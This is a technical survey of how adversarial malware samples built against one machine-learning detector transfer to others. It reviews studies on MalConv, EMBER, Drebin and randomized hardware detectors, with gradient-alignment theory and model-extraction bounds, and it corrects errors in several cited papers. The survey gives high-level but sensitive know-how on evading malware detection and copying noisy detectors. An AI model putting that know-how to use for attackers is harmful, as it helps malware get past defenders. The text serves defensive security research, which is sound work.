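Each percentage is a share of the files that the detector caught before they were altered, so none of them is a transfer rate. Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough estimate of the transfer rate, provided that few samples evaded MalConv without also evading the proxy. The estimate is 79% for MAB-Malware, close to the figure that Song and colleagues found with the same generator, and 21% for both versions of the other generator. The proxy, the target and the original malware were the same throughout, so the transfer rate between two detectors also depends on the generator.

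Learning from the proxy improved the second generator's evasion of MalConv by about the same proportion as its evasion of the proxy. But the random version evaded the antivirus products about five times as often as the learned version, and it got 34.48% of files past one of them. Kozák and colleagues conclude that a tree-based research classifier is a poor stand-in for commercial antivirus software.

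The exact percentages are less certain for two reasons. Kozák and colleagues checked each permitted change separately on benign programs and did not run the finished malware, so some of the files that evaded detection may no longer work. The evasion rate also depended heavily on the choice of malware. Their learned generator evaded the proxy 90.38% of the time on the 1,000 files they used to choose its settings, but 53.84% of the time on the test files.

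### When false alarms rise as well

Salman, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* that samples made against one detector generally do poorly against others, a very different result from the 2020 matrix. They tested MalConv, a random forest trained on some of the EMBER features, and ssdeep, a tool that recognises files similar to those it has on record. They altered malware to evade each of the three and counted how many files each detector missed before and after the changes.

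| Detector the samples were made against | Malware files | Missed by MalConv | Missed by the random forest | Missed by ssdeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 2,765 | 550 → 1,708 | 634 → 724 | 0 → 81 |
| Random forest | 1,148 | 180 → 180 | 458 → 616 | 0 → 48 |
| ssdeep | 1,889 | 365 → 359 | 288 → 476 | 0 → 1,577 |

The samples made against MalConv raised MalConv's misses by 1,158 and the random forest's by only 90. The number of files differs between rows because Salman and colleagues dropped the files that the software could not process for a given detector. Only 34% of the original malware remained for the random forest.

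The test favoured ssdeep because ssdeep's records contained the original of every test file. It only had to match each altered file to its original, which is why it missed nothing at the start. A defender who had never seen the original malware would have nothing to match the altered file against.

In the first of these experiments, MalConv's detection rate fell from 80.11% to 38.23%, while its false-alarm rate rose from 8.18% to 81.78%. False alarms rose because Salman and colleagues also altered the 1,564 benign programs to make MalConv label them as malware. They count an attack as evasive if it raises false alarms and lowers detection.

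Only the fall in detection is evasion in the ordinary sense, and it is large enough to matter on its own. The rise in false alarms comes from a separate attack that alters benign programs. An operator would not see this rise in normal use, because MalConv has not changed and would still flag about 8% of unaltered benign programs. Someone might want to cause false alarms, for example to overwhelm the people who check them, but that would not hide any malware.

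The attack largely reversed MalConv's classifications: it flagged 82% of the altered benign programs and 38% of the altered malware. False alarms would have fallen if the alterations had simply made every file look more benign, and the two rates would have been about equal if MalConv's output had become random.

The combined definition of evasion is also very easy to satisfy. On the samples made against MalConv, the random forest's detection rate fell by about 3 points and its false-alarm rate rose by about 3. Salman and colleagues acknowledge that this counts as evasion under the definition, but they also present it as evidence that the samples transfer badly.

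#### Working out the transfer rate

The table doesn't show how many samples evaded two detectors at once, so the transfer rate can't be calculated from it. Even if all 724 files that the random forest missed were among the 1,708 that evaded MalConv, the transfer rate from MalConv to the random forest would be about 42%.

A closer estimate is possible for 606 malware files that the software processed for all three detectors. Salman and colleagues also combined the detectors by voting, and their results show how many files evaded at least two detectors and how many evaded all three. After the alteration against MalConv:

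- 365 files evaded MalConv, 231 evaded the random forest and 17 evaded ssdeep.
- 143 files evaded at least two detectors, and 8 of these evaded all three.

ssdeep missed only 17 files, including those 8, so at most 9 of the 143 files evaded ssdeep and just one other detector. The remaining files, at least 134, evaded both MalConv and the random forest. The transfer rate is therefore between 134/365 and 143/365, or 37% to 39%.

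That alone is weak evidence of transfer, because the random forest missed 38% of all 606 altered files. A file that evaded MalConv was about as likely to evade the random forest as one that MalConv still caught. Before alteration, the random forest already missed 27% of the files that went on to evade MalConv. Altering them raised that rate by 11 points, compared with 3 points on the full set.

The same calculation isn't possible for the samples made against ssdeep, because the voting results contradict the results for the individual detectors. A system that raises an alarm only when all three detectors agree can't catch more files than any one of them catches alone. Yet the reported total for the three together is 292 of the 606 files, while ssdeep alone caught 63.

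Another result looks doubtful. For the samples made against the random forest, MalConv's misses stayed at exactly 180 across 1,148 files but fell from 147 to 65 on 606 of those files. Both can be true only if its misses on the other 542 rose by exactly 82.

### Features, architecture and generator

Salman and colleagues attribute the weak transfer in their study largely to the detectors' different features. The Android results partly support this, since changing the feature set lowered the success rate of finished samples from 59.4% to 42.5%. But EMBER and MalConv also use different inputs, and more than 80% of samples transferred between them. Different features protect a detector only if the alteration leaves those features mostly unchanged. An alteration that affects a large part of a file can change both its raw bytes and the statistics calculated from them.

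The effect of architecture also depends on the attack. McFadden and colleagues also tested an older attack that works on each sample separately, using twenty queries and proxies of the same type as the target. It evaded a linear classifier 99.1% of the time and DRMD only 25.2%. REPLICANT evaded the linear classifier just as often, but it evaded DRMD 90.2% of the time. Testing with only the older attack would have made DRMD seem far more robust than it was.

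For these reasons, a single table ranking the detectors or studies by percentage would be misleading. MAB-Malware would appear with more than 80% from one study and 60.1% from another, though the two results nearly agree once the second is recalculated with a similar denominator. The 37% to 39% calculated from the 2024 study would rank just below the 41.3% that McFadden and colleagues found when classifier and features both differed. But McFadden and colleagues excluded all malware that any of their classifiers missed at the start, while the 2024 figure includes many files that the random forest would have missed anyway. The 52.9% from Alevcan and colleagues would rank above both, although it counts errors on benign files and comes from altered vectors, not programs.

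## Why an evasion built on one model fools another

Evasive malware transfers when the changes that lower the proxy's score also push the target's score below its threshold. Most research on why two models respond similarly to the same changes concerns image classifiers, but two of the main studies also used Android malware. One of them, by Demontis and colleagues, starts from a short calculation with the models' input gradients.

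### One step along the proxy's gradient

Demontis and colleagues measure transfer by the target's loss on the altered sample. For malware, they define the loss as the negative of the score, so the loss rises as the score falls.

Let *x* be a program's feature vector and δ the change that the attacker makes to it. Let *g* be the target's input gradient at *x*, and *h* the proxy's. If the change is small, or the loss rises at a nearly constant rate, then

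target's loss at (*x* + δ) ≈ target's loss at *x* + δ · *g*

where δ · *g* means multiplying each feature's change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up the results.

The attacker can't see *g* and has to choose δ with the proxy. Of all changes of length *e*, the one that raises the proxy's loss fastest lies along *h*, so δ = *e* × *h* / ‖*h*‖, where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. Putting this into the first formula gives

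rise in the target's loss ≈ *e* × ‖*g*‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If it is negative, the step that fools the proxy makes the target more confident that the program is malware. An attacker with full access to the target would follow *g* itself and raise the loss by *e* × ‖*g*‖, so the cosine is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

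Demontis and colleagues explain transfer with three quantities:

- The size of the target's gradient, ‖*g*‖, depends on the target alone. A target whose score changes steeply is easier to fool from any proxy.
- Gradient alignment, cos θ, depends on the pair of models.
- The variability of the proxy's loss does not appear in the formula. It is the variance of the loss at a given point when the attacker trains the same kind of proxy repeatedly on fresh samples of similar data. If it is high, the attacker's search may end at a peak in the loss that exists only in one particular proxy.

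All three depend on a model's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data. Designers reduce complexity through regularisation, for example by penalising large weights. A strongly regularised model tends to have small gradients and a stable loss. The account therefore predicts that simple models are easier to defend and also work better as proxies for building attacks.

Gradient sizes are only comparable between models trained with the same algorithm. Multiplying all of a detector's scores by ten would make its gradient and margins ten times larger without changing any label. In Demontis and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradient of any model but was not the easiest to fool.

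### Going past the proxy's boundary

A rise in loss helps the attacker only if it moves the sample across the boundary. Suppose the target's score is 2*a* + *b*, the proxy's is *a* + 2*b*, and both have a threshold of 3. A program with *a* = *b* = 1.5 scores 4.5 on each, 1.5 above the threshold. Both gradients have length √5, and the cosine between them is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = 0.8. Assume for now that the attacker can reduce both features freely.

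| Length of step | *a* and *b* after the step | Proxy's score minus threshold | Target's score minus threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.84 | 1.125 and 0.75 | −0.375 | 0 |

A step slightly longer than 0.67 evades the proxy, but the target still detects the program by a margin of 0.3. To evade both, the attacker has to go about 25% further, to just past 0.84. A sample that evades the proxy by a wide margin is therefore more likely to transfer than one that barely evades it.

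Evading a linear target with margin *m* takes a step of *m* / (‖*g*‖ × cos θ). When both models have the same margin and gradient size, this is 1/cos θ times the shortest step that evades the proxy. That ratio is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.8, 2 at 0.5 and 10 at 0.1. Poor alignment therefore lengthens the required step, but it prevents transfer only when that step exceeds what the attacker can change or when the cosine is zero or negative. To account for this, Demontis and colleagues pushed each sample as far past the proxy's boundary as their limit allowed.

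*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), the other study that used Android malware, measured the distances directly by moving inputs in a straight line until each model changed its answer. For neural networks that classify handwritten digits, the proxy's boundary was 1.64 away on average in the direction of the attack. The proxy's and target's boundaries were 0.32 apart on average, so the attacker had to go at most about 20% further on average.

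When Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained the target by including attacked inputs in its training, the gap between the two models' boundaries grew to 0.63. This made little difference, because the attack could move inputs by as much as 5. For most pairs of models, including those trained on Android malware, the gap was smaller than the distance from the input to either boundary. The main exception was a support vector machine used as the proxy for digits, where the gaps were much larger. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how their version handled more than two classes, which a malware detector with two labels doesn't have to do.

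### The tests on Android malware

Demontis and colleagues tested their explanation on Drebin, a collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. An app counted as malicious if at least five of ten antivirus scanners flagged it. The full data have around a million yes-or-no features. The researchers kept the 5,000 that best separated the two classes, and this cut reduced detection by only about 2% on average.

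They trained six kinds of model on 30,000 apps and tested them on 66,944. The models were linear and non-linear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers, neural networks and random forests, each in a simpler and a more complex version. The attack could only add features, up to 30 for each of 1,000 malware samples. The detectors ran at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, much closer to what everyday use requires than the rates of the hardware detectors described earlier.

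The simpler version of a model was harder to fool directly and worked better as a proxy. The researchers compared the two versions in each of ten repetitions and tested whether one did better more often than expected by chance. For direct attacks with five added features, the *p*-value was below 0.01 for all five kinds of model that have gradients, which means the complex version did worse in every repetition. For transferred attacks with 30 added features, the *p*-value was below 0.01 for both kinds of support vector machine and for the ridge classifier. It was 0.02 for logistic regression and neural networks, which means the simpler proxy did better in nine of the ten repetitions.

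These tests show the direction of the effect but not its size, since a proxy that did better by only a tenth of a point would still count as better. The repetitions also used the same collection of apps, so they can't show whether another collection would give the same result.

Gradient alignment also correlated with how closely the change made against the proxy matched the change a direct attack would have made. In the digit tests, it also correlated with the ratio that the formula predicts, which is the target's error under a transferred attack divided by its error under a direct one. Proxies trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well as those trained on all of it, so an attacker may need only a small collection of similar programs.

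### Shared directions

Gradient alignment describes how two models respond alike without explaining why. One proposed explanation is that different models learn similar weights, but *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, cites work that found dissimilar weights in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Tramèr and colleagues instead studied how many different changes fool the same model. In a linear model, a change works if it is long enough and points closely enough along the gradient. They prove that at most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each form an angle with the gradient whose cosine is at least α. If an attacker can make a change five times as long as the shortest one that works, a cosine of 0.2 is enough, so up to 25 perpendicular directions can work if the model has that many features. The more such directions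 each of two models has, the more likely they are to share some.

In a test on two neural networks for handwritten digits, an average of 44 perpendicular directions fooled the proxy, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions found fooled the target 89% of the time. Two convolutional networks, a type designed for images, shared far fewer directions. Fifteen fooled the proxy and only two of those also fooled the target, though mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

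The Android test used a balanced part of Drebin with 1,000 features. Yes-or-no features don't allow small steps in arbitrary directions, so the researchers looked for separate groups of up to ten features to change. For 89% of samples, changing at least one group fooled the proxy. On average, 42 groups fooled the proxy, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Changing ten features at random did not increase errors, so the evasions did not succeed simply because the detector was fragile. A defender who blocked one group would still face many others. However, the researchers did not check whether the altered programs would work.

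Later work on images offers some support for shared directions. *PubDef* (2023) tested 264 transfer attacks, made by combining 24 proxies with 11 attack methods, and found that training a model against a few of them covered the space they shared. Two groups of attacks with different limits on the size of a change had an average cosine similarity of 0.17, which is low but well above the near-zero value expected of random directions in thousands of dimensions. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) builds on the same idea and argues that a defender can't realistically test every region of overlap with every possible proxy.

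### Features learned from the same data

The directions may be common to many models because they come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by shifting each sample in the direction from its own class's average to the other's, which requires no proxy. On Drebin, the shift changed fewer than ten of 1,000 features on average. It cut accuracy from above 94% for both models tested to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

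*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more general explanation. It calls a feature useful if the feature correlates with the correct label, and robust if it stays useful after the attacker makes the worst permitted change. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a model uses any useful feature, including fragile ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Two models trained on similar data will pick up many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses them will fool both.

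"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment to test whether fragile features help with classification. The researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly until a model assigned it to a wrong class. They then labelled each photograph as that wrong class and trained a new model on the result. To a person, nearly every label would look wrong. Yet the new model classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all photographs from the same class were given the same wrong label. Guessing would give 10%. The new model could only have learned this from the small alterations, apart from a little information that may have leaked through the robust features.

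Ilyas and colleagues also trained five model designs on such altered photographs. The designs that learned more from the photographs were fooled more often by evasions built on the original model, as the explanation predicts. Five designs is a small sample, though, and evasion has other causes. They cite work by Nakkiran, who built alterations that fool one model but do not transfer to others, and from which a new model learns nothing useful.

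The definitions fit malware well if "permitted change" means a change that keeps the program working. If an operation is common in ordinary software and an attacker can add it freely, its absence is a useful but fragile sign of malware. An operation that the malware needs and the attacker can't remove is a robust sign. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* cites earlier findings that classifiers reading raw files learn to associate labels with bytes unrelated to malicious behaviour. Two such classifiers could learn the same association from similar collections of malware.

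But models trained on the same data don't necessarily learn the same features. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to distinguish the digits 3 and 7, and over 60% of evasions transferred between them. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. The quadratic model could use this pattern because it multiplies pixels together, but the linear model couldn't. Evasions stopped transferring in either direction, though both models remained easy to fool.

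#### Recent tests with robust models

Two recent studies found that adversarially trained (robust) models share more weaknesses with each other than ordinary models do. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fragile features cause most transfer, because adversarial training makes models rely less on those features. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared the input regions that image classifiers are most sensitive to. The similarity was near zero between two ordinary models, or between an ordinary and a robust one, but consistently positive between robust models. Transfer followed the same pattern. Among the robust models, a standard attack transferred about as well as the strongest attack designed for transfer.

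*Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that attacks transfer well between adversarially trained models. It used integrated gradients, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a model's answer, and found that these robust models rely more on recognisable parts of an image, while ordinary ones rely on texture and fine detail. It concludes that changes to meaningful features affect more models. It also found that robust models were better proxies in general, but in Wang, Zheng and colleagues' tests, attacks transferred poorly between robust and ordinary models.

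These results fit gradient alignment better than an account based only on fragile features, since any shared feature can align two models. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), an earlier reply to Ilyas and colleagues, argued that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. The results suggest that if several malware vendors harden their detectors in the same way, the remaining evasions may transfer more easily between them. None of these studies has shown this for malware, and hardening could still reduce the total number of evasions.

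### Why smoothness matters

The first-order formula uses the target's gradient at the starting point, but that gradient can change along the way. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β for each unit of distance. In that case, a step of length *e* raises the target's loss by at least

*e* × ‖*g*‖ × cos θ − β*e*²/2.

In the worked example, the target was linear, so β was zero and a step of 0.84 was enough. If β were 0.5, the attacker would need a step of about 0.97 to be certain of evading the target. A shorter step might still work, but the attacker couldn't be sure of that from the gradient at the starting point.

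*TRS* (2021) uses smoothness to prove a minimum and a maximum for the probability of transfer. This is the share of all inputs that both models classify correctly before the change and give the attacker's chosen label after it. The minimum has the form *C* − *k*√(1 − *S*), where *S* is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, and *C* and *k* are positive. Because of the square root, the guarantee weakens quickly as *S* falls below 1. At a cosine of 0.8, the subtracted term is already 45% of its value for perpendicular gradients.

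The maximum is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂) / [*L* − *eB*(1 + √((1 + *S*)/2)) − β*e*²]

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the models' average losses on unaltered inputs, and *B* is a limit on the size of their gradients. *L* is the lowest loss that either model gives the attacker's label on any unaltered input, and *S* is now the highest cosine between the gradients. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients. It appears because a single change that must fool both models can do no better than follow the direction halfway between their gradients.

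Suppose *r*₁ + *r*₂ = 0.2, *L* = 4, *eB* = 1.8 and β*e*² = 0.2. The maximum is 27.5% if the gradients are always perpendicular, but 100% if they can coincide, which is no useful limit. If the models are rougher and β*e*² is 0.9, the formula gives more than 100% even for perpendicular gradients. Perpendicular gradients alone don't prevent transfer, because two boundaries can lie close together while the models' gradients point in different directions almost everywhere.

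These limits would be hard to use to predict a real transfer rate, because they depend on the most extreme cosine at any input, while Demontis and colleagues report averages. A single unaltered sample near the boundary can also make *L* so small that the maximum is useless.

The experiments show the effect of roughness more clearly. *TRS* trained groups of models on CIFAR-10 and attacked each group. A group trained only to have perpendicular gradients classified 56.1% of photographs correctly after a single-step attack, but 0% after a 50-step attack that could change each pixel only half as much. The gradient at the starting point was evidently a poor guide to the surface around it. A group also trained for smoothness scored 44.2% and 50.5% on the same attacks. These attacks had full access to the models, so they support the reasoning about smoothness but don't measure transfer.

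Theory published in October 2026 still relies on similar conditions. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that one attack on models that handle images and text should transfer better than another when both take a single step from the same starting point. The proof assumes a limit on how fast the target's gradient changes and a particular relationship between the gradients of the different models.

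### When the attacker can only add things

The cosine formula measures a change by its straight-line length, which suits small adjustments to many pixels. For yes-or-no features, a limit on the number of features changed is more natural. The best attack then changes the features with the largest entries in the proxy's gradient, and its effect on the target depends on how much weight the target gives those features.

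In the earlier example, an attacker who could change only one feature would choose *b*, which lowers the proxy's score by 2 per unit and the target's by 1. A direct attack on the target would change *a* and lower its score by 2 per unit, so the transferred attack would keep half of the direct attack's effect. If the attacker could instead change both features by the same amount, both scores would fall by 3 per unit and the transferred attack would keep the full effect. For the same two models, the fraction kept is therefore 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on how the attacker's changes are limited.

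The ordinary cosine is even less reliable when the attacker can only raise feature values. For example, if three features have weights of (3, −1, 0) in the target and (3, 0, −1) in the proxy, the cosine between them is 0.9. But the attacker can't reduce the first feature, and raising the third lowers only the proxy's score, so the evasion doesn't transfer. With weights of (3, 0, −1) in the target and (0, 3, −1) in the proxy, the cosine is only 0.1, yet raising the third feature lowers both scores equally. To predict transfer between malware detectors, researchers should therefore calculate alignment over the features that the attacker would raise.

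If the two detectors use different features, we can't compare their gradients, but we can still compare how each permitted change to the program affects each detector's score. An evasion is likely to transfer if the changes that lower the proxy's score most also lower the target's. Tramèr and colleagues reason that evasions made against one model wouldn't transfer to another trained on a separate set of features. That holds if the attacker can change one set without affecting the other, but the high transfer between EMBER and MalConv suggests this is not always possible.

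McFadden and colleagues point out that when the proxy and target share features, what a policy has learned about how each change affects those features remains correct, even if the classifiers differ.

### Trees, interactions and misleading gradients

Decision trees have no useful gradient. A tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, so the first-order formula predicts no effect right up to the threshold. Attackers can avoid this problem by using another kind of model as the proxy.

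Demontis and colleagues found that random forests were easy to fool on handwritten digits but much more robust on Drebin. One tree for digits checked whether a pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised it from 0 to 0.028. The digit attack changed nearly every pixel a little, so it probably affected at least one decision on every path through a tree. The Drebin attack changed at most 30 of 5,000 features, so it was very unlikely to affect every tree in the forest.

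If 24 of the 30 trees in a random forest vote that a program is malware, the attacker has to change ten votes to leave a minority of 14. If each added feature can affect only three trees, the attacker must add at least four, while an attack that changes every feature could affect all 30 trees. This fits the results of Alevcan and colleagues, whose attack altered every feature and got past a random forest fairly often. A forest that resists small sets of changes may therefore not resist alterations to much of a file.

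Yes-or-no features cause a related problem for neural networks. The smallest possible change is from 0 to 1, and the gradient at 0 may not predict the effect of a change that large. Features can also interact. Suppose a program's score minus the threshold is 1 − 2*bc*, where *b* and *c* both start at 0. The gradient is zero for both features, and adding either one alone has no effect. Adding both lowers the result to −1, and the program evades detection. An attacker who followed the gradient would never find this evasion, and a researcher who relied on the gradient would think the target was safe.

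The formula also implies that a transferred attack cannot do better than a direct one, since the cosine is at most 1. Demontis and colleagues found exceptions in their experiments on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, and they cite earlier work that found the same for evasion. A direct search can get stuck at a small peak in the target's loss, while a search on a smoother proxy can move past that peak to a better solution.

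Small gradients can mislead for a similar reason. Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes a model's gradient uninformative but leaves its decision boundary almost where it was. Direct attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the target looks robust by the first of Demontis and colleagues' three measures. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the nearly unchanged boundary is why evasions made against an undefended model can still fool a defended one.

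## Why randomness should reduce transfer

Transfer depends on the target responding to an alteration much as the attacker's proxy does, and randomness in the target could make their responses less similar in two ways. First, the target's random answers mislabel some of the programs used to train the proxy, so the proxy may learn the wrong decision boundary. Second, the target's own boundary may have moved by the time the finished malware runs. Islam and colleagues claim both benefits for their hardware detector, and they expect less transfer even from malware built using an exact copy of its model.

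Designers can make a detector random by switching among several models, as Khasawneh and colleagues do, by disturbing the arithmetic inside one model, as Islam and colleagues do, or by adding noise to the input features before the model scores them.

These ideas have a mixed record on images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) adds Gaussian noise to copies of a photograph and returns the label those copies receive most often. This guarantees a correct label for 49% of ImageNet photographs under any change of total length below 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee comes from averaging over the noise, not from making the classifier unpredictable to the attacker. Choosing among models at random has worked less well. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that Dbouk and Shanbhag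 broke a leading defence of this kind by large margins in 2022, and it lists "when does randomization help?" as an open question.

### Noisy training labels

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove that if a defender can learn a deterministic detector efficiently, an attacker with enough of its answers can copy it as precisely as they like. The attacker can train models from the same class the defender used, looking for one that matches all the detector's answers. At least one exists, because the detector itself belongs to that class.

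When some of the target's answers are random, no proxy model matches them all, but the attacker can still look for one that matches most of them. Suppose the attacker submits 100 similar malware programs and the target mislabels each with a probability of 10%. The target labels about 90 as malware and 10 as benign. Unless the proxy is flexible enough to memorise the exceptions, it will learn that programs of this kind are malware, just as it would have without the noise.

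Xian, Hong and Ding (2022) prove in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* that if a detector flips its label with a probability below 50% on every input, the noiseless detector is the model that disagrees least with the noisy answers on average. The proof assumes unlimited queries and an attacker who can train the same class of models as the detector.

With limited queries, noise makes copying more expensive. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) calculates the cost for an attacker who repeats each query and keeps the most common answer. If *q* queries would be enough without noise, and no answer is wrong with a probability above *r*, then the attacker can succeed with

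8*q* × ln(*q*/δ) / (1 − 2*r*)²

queries in total, where δ is a small allowance for failure. The factor 8/(1 − 2*r*)² is 12.5 when *r* is 0.1, 200 when it is 0.4 and 5,000 when it is 0.48. At 0.5 the answers carry no information and the factor becomes infinite.

Attackers can use far fewer queries than this formula gives. In an experiment from the same paper, the researchers copied a linear model with 64 features using 900 queries. When the model flipped 40% of its labels, they needed 36,546 queries, about 41 times as many, with an algorithm that tolerates noise without repeating every query. The formula gives about 1.8 million for this case with δ at 0.05. At $0.0001 per query, the flipped labels raised the researchers' cost from 9 cents to $3.65. Copying a malware detector would probably cost more, because these algorithms make up whatever feature vectors they need, and many such vectors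 don't correspond to any program.

Noise therefore hinders the attacker most when the attacker has little data. This may partly explain why, in the tests by Islam and colleagues, the proxy trained on the target's training data copied the target more closely than the proxy trained on a separate set. The target's training set held 1,800 programs and the separate set held 900, so the first proxy had twice as much data for averaging out the noise.

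An attacker who trains the proxy on independently labelled programs never sees the detector's random answers. In that case, randomness can reduce transfer only by moving the decision boundary the detector uses to classify the finished malware.

### Noise that depends on the input

The results above assume that each answer is right more often than it is wrong. A defender can avoid that condition by adding most of the noise near the decision boundary. In an example from Xian and colleagues, the detector answers by coin flip inside a region near the boundary and truthfully everywhere else. The attacker then can't use the answers to distinguish the real model from one that gives the opposite label throughout the region and the same label elsewhere.

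Suppose the region contains 10% of all inputs. An attacker who picks one of the two models at random has an error of either 0% or 10%, so the expected error is 5%. But the coin flips also make the detector wrong on 5% of inputs. The defender therefore loses one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point added to the attacker's expected error.

Xian and colleagues compare this with published tests of a defence that flips 48% of labels near the boundary. After 1,000 queries, about 90% of the defence's answers matched the undefended model's, while the attacker's copy matched the undefended model on only about 62% of inputs. As queries rose to 20,000, both figures moved towards 80%, so the defence lost its clear early advantage.

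Some kinds of noise prevent one way of copying a model but not another. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* reports tests of a defence by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, which draws a new linear model for every query from a distribution of accurate ones. Algorithms that chose each query based on earlier answers failed to recover the model, but simpler ones that learned from an ordinary batch of queries succeeded. The adaptive algorithms probably failed because they concentrate on inputs near the boundary, where the answers vary most between draws.

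A detector that adds Gaussian noise to its score is an intermediate case. The probability that the noise flips its answer approaches 50% near the boundary and is lower everywhere else. With enough data, the attacker can therefore still find the noiseless boundary, though the proxy will learn its exact position last. The attacker can allow for a small error in that position by altering the malware a little further.

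### Copying a random mixture

For a detector that switches among several classifiers, Vorobeychik and Li calculate how closely an attacker can copy it with unlimited answers. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that the detector uses classifier *j*, and *D*ᵢⱼ the share of inputs on which classifiers *i* and *j* give different labels. If the attacker copies classifier *i* exactly, the copy disagrees with the detector only when the detector uses some other classifier *j* that gives a different label. An attacker who copies the best choice of *i* therefore has an error of

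min over *i* of Σ *p*ⱼ*D*ᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all *j* other than *i*. This is Theorem 2.2 in their paper. It gives an upper limit on the error of the best possible copy, because some model outside the mixture might match the detector more closely than any classifier in it.

The paper's Proposition 2.4 states that the formula is exact for two classifiers. The attacker can always match the detector where the classifiers agree, and does best where they disagree by copying the one the detector uses more often. The attacker's lowest possible error is then *D* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of using the first classifier. If two equally likely classifiers disagree on 20% of inputs, any copy has an error of at least 10%, so it can agree with the detector at most 90% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li note that the formula is not exact in general for three or more classifiers.

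Accurate classifiers limit this kind of error. Two classifiers can only disagree where one of them is wrong, so *D* is at most the sum of their error rates. The attacker's error is therefore at most twice the error rate of the worst classifier (Corollary 2.3 of the paper). If two equally likely classifiers are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the best copy disagrees with the detector at most 1% of the time.

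Vorobeychik and Li saw the same effect in an experiment on spam. They split the features of Enron emails into two separate sets, trained a classifier on each, and switched between them with equal probability. This made the detector harder to copy when the classifiers were trained on few emails, but the advantage shrank as the training set grew. They attribute this to the classifiers becoming more alike. The same could happen to malware detectors that improve with more training data.

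### How the hardware papers restate the theorem

Khasawneh and colleagues combine the theorem and the corollary into one statement about their detector. In their version, the lowest error the attacker can achieve is the sum in Theorem 2.2, and the highest is twice the largest classifier error. Islam and colleagues make the same statement about their own detector, and both papers cite Vorobeychik and Li for it.

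The original does not support the lower limit. An attacker can always reach the error in Theorem 2.2 by copying one of the classifiers, so if the formula is inexact, as it can be with three or more classifiers, the true minimum must be lower. Khasawneh and colleagues also write *p*ᵢ where the original has *p*ⱼ, which can change the result only when there are three or more classifiers with unequal probabilities.

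The paper's numerical example has a separate mistake. It uses two equally likely classifiers with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, and puts the attacker's error between 0.15 and 0.4. If the better classifier is wrong only where the other is also wrong, the two disagree on 0.1 of inputs. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 0.3. The attacker's error is half the disagreement, so it lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and the example's lower bound is actually the upper bound.

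| | Disagreement between the classifiers | Smallest error the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| All the better classifier's mistakes shared | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| No mistakes shared | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Range given by Khasawneh and colleagues | – | 0.15 to 0.4 |

The figure of 0.15 is also the detector's average error rate. A proxy that labelled every program correctly would disagree with the detector as often as the detector was wrong, so an attacker who can train such a proxy never needs to accept a copying error larger than this rate.

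The range that Islam and colleagues give for their detector at 0.7 volts, 0.35 to 0.45, has a similar problem. If 0.45 is twice the largest error of any faulty version, each faulty version is wrong on at most 22.5% of programs. The fault-free detector is wrong on 7.3%, so it differs from any faulty version on at most 29.8%. An attacker who copied it would therefore have a smaller error than the supposed minimum of 35%. The attacker would not need a more complex model, because the same network design can represent the fault-free detector.

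### Copying errors that offer no protection

An attacker's proxy can be good even when its copying error is large. Suppose a detector switches with equal probability among three classifiers, each wrong on a non-overlapping 10% of inputs. Any two of them disagree on 20% of inputs. If the attacker copies one exactly, the detector uses a different one two-thirds of the time, so the copying error is 2/3 × 20%, or about 13.3%.

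A proxy that takes a majority vote of the three classifiers does better. All three are right on 70% of inputs, where the proxy always matches the detector. On the other 30%, two are right and one is wrong, so the vote is right and the detector gives a different answer a third of the time. The proxy's copying error is therefore 10%, the lowest possible for any proxy.

Yet this proxy is correct about every input, so its copying error consists entirely of the detector's mistakes. The attacker has a more accurate model than any of the three classifiers, but a researcher who measured only the 90% agreement rate might conclude that randomness had partly protected the detector from copying.

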